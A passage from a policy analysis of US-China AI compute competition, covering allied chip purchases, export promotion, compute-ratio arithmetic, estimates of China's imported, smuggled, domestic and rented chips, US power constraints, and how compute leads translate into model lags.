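Japan and South Korea were both in the diffusion rule's top group, so they were among the countries with the least to fear from it. They are probably trying alternatives mainly to lower running costs and support local industry. The countries whose chip purchases BIS would have capped have no comparable chipmakers to turn to.

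### Should allied clusters count as part of the strategy?

If a cluster in Britain can do work for the United States, it makes sense to count it on the American side of the compute ratio. Egan proposes a similar arrangement for Britain and Australia, which already share military technology with the United States through the AUKUS pact. She would make both countries trusted partners in frontier AI, so that American companies could build the largest clusters there when they run short of power at home.

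Egan would offer most other partners computing power below the frontier, along with help using AI. Her priorities include India and Brazil, and each would get its own agreement. Like the diffusion rule, her plan would rank countries, but it would rely mainly on offers instead of caps. A country that got a smaller offer could still buy chips on the market.

GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, published early in Trump's second term, calls for "strategic promotion" as a third part of the strategy, alongside building at home and denying China chips. It proposes that the US government finance data centers abroad, train people to use American AI and sign trade agreements that encourage other countries to rely on it. The export packages that Trump ordered in July 2025 take much the same approach.

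Funding for that program is uncertain. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the program, notes that the two main lending agencies have large budgets but have reserved none of that money for AI. It wants them to set aside about $75 billion. It also admits that exporters have few incentives to join beyond faster licensing and help from American diplomats.

Many Europeans object that these plans would increase their dependence on foreign technology. A Commission report presented in June 2026 warned that reliance on foreign cloud and AI companies would "expose data to third-country access and carry risks to service continuity". It listed the EU's five largest cloud providers, all American. A company in Frankfurt that rents from one of them is using a service subject to American law, and probably chips subject to it as well.

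Trump's 2025 threat to restrict chips for Europe gives European buyers a concrete reason to worry about being cut off. Egan proposes technical protections for partners' data, but encryption doesn't help a customer whose supplier is no longer allowed to serve it. Some of the European demand for local suppliers comes from companies that would profit from it. Egan's evidence for that demand includes a European technology industry coalition's call to buy local.

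South Korea has more bargaining power than most buyers because Nvidia depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. If the US government cut off Korean buyers, it would put American clusters at risk. India and Poland have no similar leverage.

### What allied purchases take from the American buildout

All four buyers purchase American chips, the only response they share, and their national programs mostly add to those purchases. This helps American chipmakers, but while chips are scarce, each chip sold to these buyers is one that an American company could have used. The table compares the plans with IFP's estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. It counts every planned chip as a B300, which is a generous assumption.

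| Plan | Chips | Share of one year's American output | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, all buyers | 260,000 | 3.8% | 10,000 government chips in use, November 2026 |
| EU gigafactories, all seven at minimum size | 700,000 | 10.2% | None ordered |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 | 0.6% | Available to rent, end of 2025 |

The effect in any one year is smaller because South Korea is spreading its purchase over several years and Europe won't need most of its chips until 2028, when output should be much higher. American companies that are waiting for electricity lose even less.

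Japan and South Korea have also promised at least $750 billion of investment in the United States, and the America First Policy Institute expects many of the projects to be data centers or chip factories. If a tenth went to data centers, it would equal about 11 percent of what the biggest American technology companies were expected to spend on clusters in 2026. As with the Gulf money, shortages of turbines and chips limit how much computing capacity this investment can add. The two countries made these promises in return for lower tariffs, which Washington could have offered without any chip controls.

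## Whether the two halves reinforce each other: the compute figures

The United States can pull ahead of China in compute by building more or by leaving China with less. The compute ratio puts both on one scale:

compute ratio = US compute ÷ (compute the rival makes + imports + rents)

Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10. The table compares what happens if the United States builds 2 more units, if it denies China 2 units, and if 2 units move from Chinese users to American ones.

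| Change | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 | 7 | 60 |
| Build 2 | 72 | 10 | 7.2 | 62 |
| Deny 2 | 70 | 8 | 8.75 | 62 |
| Move 2 | 72 | 8 | 9 | 64 |

Denying China 2 units raises the ratio much more than building 2 because China starts with so little. The United States would need to build 17.5 more units to reach a ratio of 8.75 by building alone. The gap grows by 2 units either way. The ratio is a better guide to how many months ahead a country is, while the gap better shows how much more AI work it can do.

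Moving 2 units of compute from the rival to the home country raises the ratio of home to rival compute by 2, slightly more than the 1.95 from adding the separate effects of building (0.2) and denial (1.75). The total is higher because the two effects multiply. Building multiplies the ratio by 1.029 and denial multiplies it by 1.25, so together they multiply it by 1.286. The result would be the same if two agencies ran the policies without coordinating. The absolute gap in compute grows by 4 units, 2 from each policy. The policies would reinforce each other only if one changed how well the other works.

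A chip shortage can create such a link. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that when supply can't grow, for each H200 made for China, the United States loses Blackwells with 1.7 times the H200's processing power. At that rate, denying China 2 units of processing power would add 3.4 units in the United States and bring the ratio to about 9.2.

### How much compute each country has

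The real numbers are close to the example. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of 7.2. Epoch AI published these shares in October 2026, using customs records and estimates of Chinese production. IFP puts the United States' share at roughly 75 percent.

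Customs records list a chip under the country that imports it, so a server in Malaysia that ByteDance rents doesn't count as Chinese. They can also miss chips that smugglers declare as something else.

Counting by owner gives China an even smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The estimate excludes smuggled chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, though some of their chips are outside the United States.

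China looks much stronger when measured by electricity. Everlyn and colleagues put its data center capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States at the end of 2026, a ratio of only 2.3. They track more than 1,000 Chinese sites building by building, because published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. But data center capacity can include ordinary servers or outdated chips.

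Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China at about 11 percent of AI compute, measured in gigawatts. That is roughly twice its share by processing power, so Chinese companies' chips seem to use about twice as much electricity as the world average for the same work.

The American lead in compute for training frontier models may be larger than 7 to 1. IFP puts that lead at about 16 to 1, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report. A national total is a poor guide to training compute because most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, as Epoch AI notes. Much of it runs finished models or other services.

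*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest cluster, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What China makes, imports and rents

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each part of China's total compute separately. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit performance by the H100's.

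| Source of compute | Estimate, in H100 equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

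Company filings make the legal imports fairly easy to count. For smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk ran thousands of simulations, drew each unknown at random from a plausible range, and took the median result. These estimates are fragile. News of one alleged smuggling plot, involving executives of the server maker Supermicro, raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A colleague who worked backward from the needs of Chinese models also arrived at roughly 2.8 million in total, which is reassuring, although both methods could share the same mistaken assumptions.

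Converting chips to H100 equivalents also undervalues some of them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s, although each H20 may be better than an H100 at running trained models.

IFP's October 2026 estimate was higher, at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, of which about 1 million were rented. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips supplying about 65 percent. Chinese officials' own count was 2,185 exaflops at the end of June, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If officials are counting 16-bit operations, their total equals about 2.2 million H100s. That is well below the 3.6 million that IFP's figures imply are inside China, but the official count may leave out smuggled chips.

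#### Restricted chips that reached China

Estimates of smuggling vary even more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's compute, not counting rented chips.

Trade statistics support the general picture. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a larger mismatch for Taiwan, where China's recorded server imports are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded exports to China. The Taiwan mismatch is partly innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia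 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much.

SemiAnalysis' total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips is hard to compare with these estimates. If all the chips were GB300s, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 770,000 chips based on TrendForce's power figure, or roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents by 8-bit performance. Older chips would provide fewer H100 equivalents for the same power.

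Better enforcement reduces the number of chips reaching China next year, but those already there will keep working until they fail or become too old to be worth running. Rented compute is easier to cut off, because Washington can press a data center owner to end the contract.

### What ending the rentals could achieve

IFP estimates that rented chips abroad provide 23 percent of China's compute in 2026 and could provide 32 percent by 2027, as Garcia Herrero reports. Both figures predate the November 2026 rule. If China lost all of the 23 percent and American compute stayed the same, the ratio would rise by 30 percent:

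1 ÷ (1 − 0.23) ≈ 1.30

On IFP's 2026 figures, the rule could raise a ratio of 7 to at most 9.1 through lost rentals. The actual effect will be smaller because BIS can still license some rentals, small sites stay under the threshold, and Chinese companies will replace part of what they lose. If American customers rented the same chips instead, the ratio would rise a little further.

The ceiling depends heavily on how much compute China rents. It would be 47 percent using IFP's figure of 32 percent, and 56 percent using ChinaTalk's figure of 36 percent. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60 percent to China's compute. Outsiders can't check this because the cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers and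 got no figures.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, combined with withdrawing the H200 licenses, would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. China would have half the compute it would otherwise have.

To get the same result by building, the United States would have to double its compute while China's stayed the same. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate a doubling takes about nine months. But China's official count of its own compute grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. If that count is even roughly right, much of the American buildout has just kept the ratio of American to Chinese compute from falling.

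#### How rentals connect the two halves

Rentals can also make American building less effective. Suppose that China owns 7.7 of the 10 units in the example and rents the other 2.3, and that rentals grow in step with American compute. If the United States doubles its 70 units to 140, China's rentals double to 4.6, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises from 7 to 11.4, a gain of 63 percent. If Washington has already ended the rentals, the same construction raises the ratio from 9.1 to 18.2, a gain of 100 percent. Denying rentals therefore increases the effect of American building, so the two policies reinforce each other in the strict sense.

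The assumption about growth is a simplification, since most of the chips China rents are in Southeast Asia and many belong to local companies. But IFP expected rentals to almost triple by the end of 2027, and compute inside China to grow by only about two-thirds. At that rate, rentals would grow about as fast as the global buildout.

Building more data centers in the United States won't by itself stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, because the November rule doesn't cover data centers there. A new cluster in Texas that rents to Chinese customers adds to both the American and Chinese compute figures. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government treat rentals as exports, but the Carnegie Endowment reports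 resistance from industry groups and foreign governments. The act had not become law by early December 2026.

### What limits building in the United States

Forecasts of AI's power needs vary widely. In January 2025, RAND researchers estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 gigawatts by 2030 if the supply of chips kept growing exponentially. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* projects that data centers will add 40 to 90 gigawatts of demand by 2030. CSIS assumed that demand for compute was practically unlimited and used earlier investment surges, such as the dot-com boom, to estimate how much the economy could build. It put the total cost at $2 trillion.

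Spending is already ahead of that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American technology companies to spend $670 billion in 2026. At that rate, those companies alone would spend $2 trillion in about three years.

Chan's (2026) testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 9 percent of the country's electricity. That is an average of 49 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2026. Data centers rarely run at full capacity, so the two figures don't conflict, but the forecast leaves little room for another four years of rapid building.

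The country has enough fuel and money to generate more power, but getting it to the site in time is difficult. Before a large data center or power plant connects to the grid, engineers must study whether existing lines and substations can carry the load, and new projects wait in a queue for this study. Many then need new transformers or high-voltage equipment, which are in short supply. Chan recommends more staff and money to process connection requests, and faster federal and local permits.

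Local opposition to AI data centers has become a national political issue. Rhodium Group describes a growing backlash at the time of the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won Congress and attacked the influence of large technology companies. The federal government can speed up its own permits and offer its own land, but most data centers still need the consent of a county or town. Opposition can therefore delay a cluster even after its owner has secured the chips, money and electricity.

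#### China has the power but not the chips

China has much less trouble supplying electricity. Chan reports that it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it wind and solar, and that in four years it has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. Wind and solar plants produce far less than their rated maximum, but even if the new ones average only a fifth of it, they supply about 86 gigawatts, well above what American data centers are expected to use in 2030. Chinese factories, homes and electric cars also need much of this power.

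Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, call the difference an "electron gap" that could help China catch up. Local politics also differ. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese towns and counties compete for data centers and have won some investments from big cities, though this has raised fears of overbuilding.

Cheap, plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips in larger numbers, but it still has to obtain those chips. China has 24 gigawatts of data centers but only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so chips still limit its computing capacity more than power does.

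The shortage of power in the United States weakens one link between the two halves, because a chip denied to China adds to the buildout only if an American company can power it. In the example, denial raises the ratio to 9 if American companies can power the denied chips and to 8.75 if they cannot. Faster grid connections would therefore make denial slightly more useful to the buildout, though China has been buying few of the chips that American companies want.

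### Does more compute produce better models?

Chinese models trail American ones by about 6.5 months, according to IFP. Chan puts the lag at "several months or more" and says American models lead on most tests, including mathematics, coding and long autonomous tasks.

Researchers usually measure the lag between American and Chinese models by timing how long a Chinese model takes to match a test score that an American model reached first. The result depends on which tests they use, and developers can train their models to do well on well-known ones. It also depends on release dates. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the lag between each country's best models could be longer than the lag between public ones.

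The lag of 6.5 months is shorter than the compute figures suggest. The estimate based on Aschenbrenner's growth rates assumed that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a compute ratio of 7.2 should give a lead of about ten months, and IFP's training ratio of 16 should give more than fourteen. A 6.5-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only 3.5. Either Chinese developers get more out of their compute, or some of their progress comes from other sources.

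#### Efficiency

Chan describes several ways Chinese companies save compute. Many of their models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. Alibaba and Moonshot AI store the numbers in their models in a 4-bit format, which saves memory but can reduce quality.

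AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that such advances won't make up for China's lack of chips. Companies constantly copy one another's methods, so no country keeps an efficiency advantage for long. The United States is probably ahead in algorithms, and researchers need compute to test new ideas. This is a good argument that China won't overtake the United States through efficiency. But the same copying also spreads American discoveries to China, which helps explain why the lag is so short.

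#### Distillation

Chinese developers also learn directly from American models. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported organized campaigns of this kind. IFP considers distillation a key reason for the short lag. Chan thinks it explains only part of China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers publish original work that their American colleagues respect.

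Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability. When American companies use a larger cluster to train a better model and sell access to it, Chinese developers can train their own models on its outputs. The buildout can therefore raise the quality of Chinese models even if no chip reaches China. A developer that relies on distillation will struggle to take the lead, but it can stay close for much less than the leader spent.

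#### Where the compute lead shows

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. That makes sense, because a company can put most of its chips into training one good model and have too few left to run experiments or serve customers. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about a shortage of advanced chips.

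Revenue fits this pattern. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But Chinese companies give away many of their models, so lower revenue doesn't necessarily mean fewer users. By April 2026, users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones, and Airbnb's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

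American data centers run many of these Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services give Chinese developers a platform for spreading their models. The compute ratio counts these data centers as American even while they help Chinese models win customers.

#### How many months denial could add

At the same growth rate, ending all the rentals IFP counts for 2026 would add about six weeks to the American lead. Doubling the ratio, as Rhodium Group projects for 2027, would add between three and four months. The safety argument for a lead depends on extra months like these, but they would shrink to weeks if AI greatly sped up research.

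Parekh (2026), a technology commentator writing in *AI*, expects the November restrictions to stretch the lead from between three and six months to nine. If compute alone accounted for the change, the compute ratio would have to rise by almost 80 percent to add three months and more than triple to add six. Parekh also factors in new efforts by American companies to stop distillation, which could extend the lead without changing the ratio.

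### Denial or American money?

China would probably have less AI compute than the United States even without export controls, because American companies spend far more. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan blames the compute shortage at Chinese startups on a lack of capital as well as on the controls.

The national shares therefore can't show how much denial has achieved. Epoch AI's figures of 72 and 10 percent would be much the same whether China lacked the money or the permission to buy more chips. China's share of ownership has fallen over time, but a country can buy more chips every year and still lose share if its rival's purchases grow faster. The 6.5-month lag is even harder to interpret, since it also depends on talent, efficiency and distillation.

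License applications give a better idea of what China would buy. Exporters asked to send China 3.4 million chips, mostly H200s, each with about the processing power of one H100. Adding all of them to IFP's 4.6 million would have cut the ratio by more than 40 percent. But applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, and Beijing turned away most of the chips that Washington approved.

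Rhodium Group's projections come closest to isolating the effect of denial because they compare different policies over the same period. The projected ratio also depends heavily on how fast chip production grows inside China. With strict enforcement, the ratio in 2030 could be 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, or 5 if it grows quickly. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through American hyperscalers, the group expects a ratio of 5 or 3, respectively.

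Even spending depends partly on export controls, since a company that can't buy good chips has less reason to build data centers. ByteDance's loan for data centers in Southeast Asia suggests that this effect matters. By Garcia Herrero's figures, the company was borrowing about $30 billion, 64 percent of it from Chinese banks, to expand where it could rent the chips it couldn't buy.
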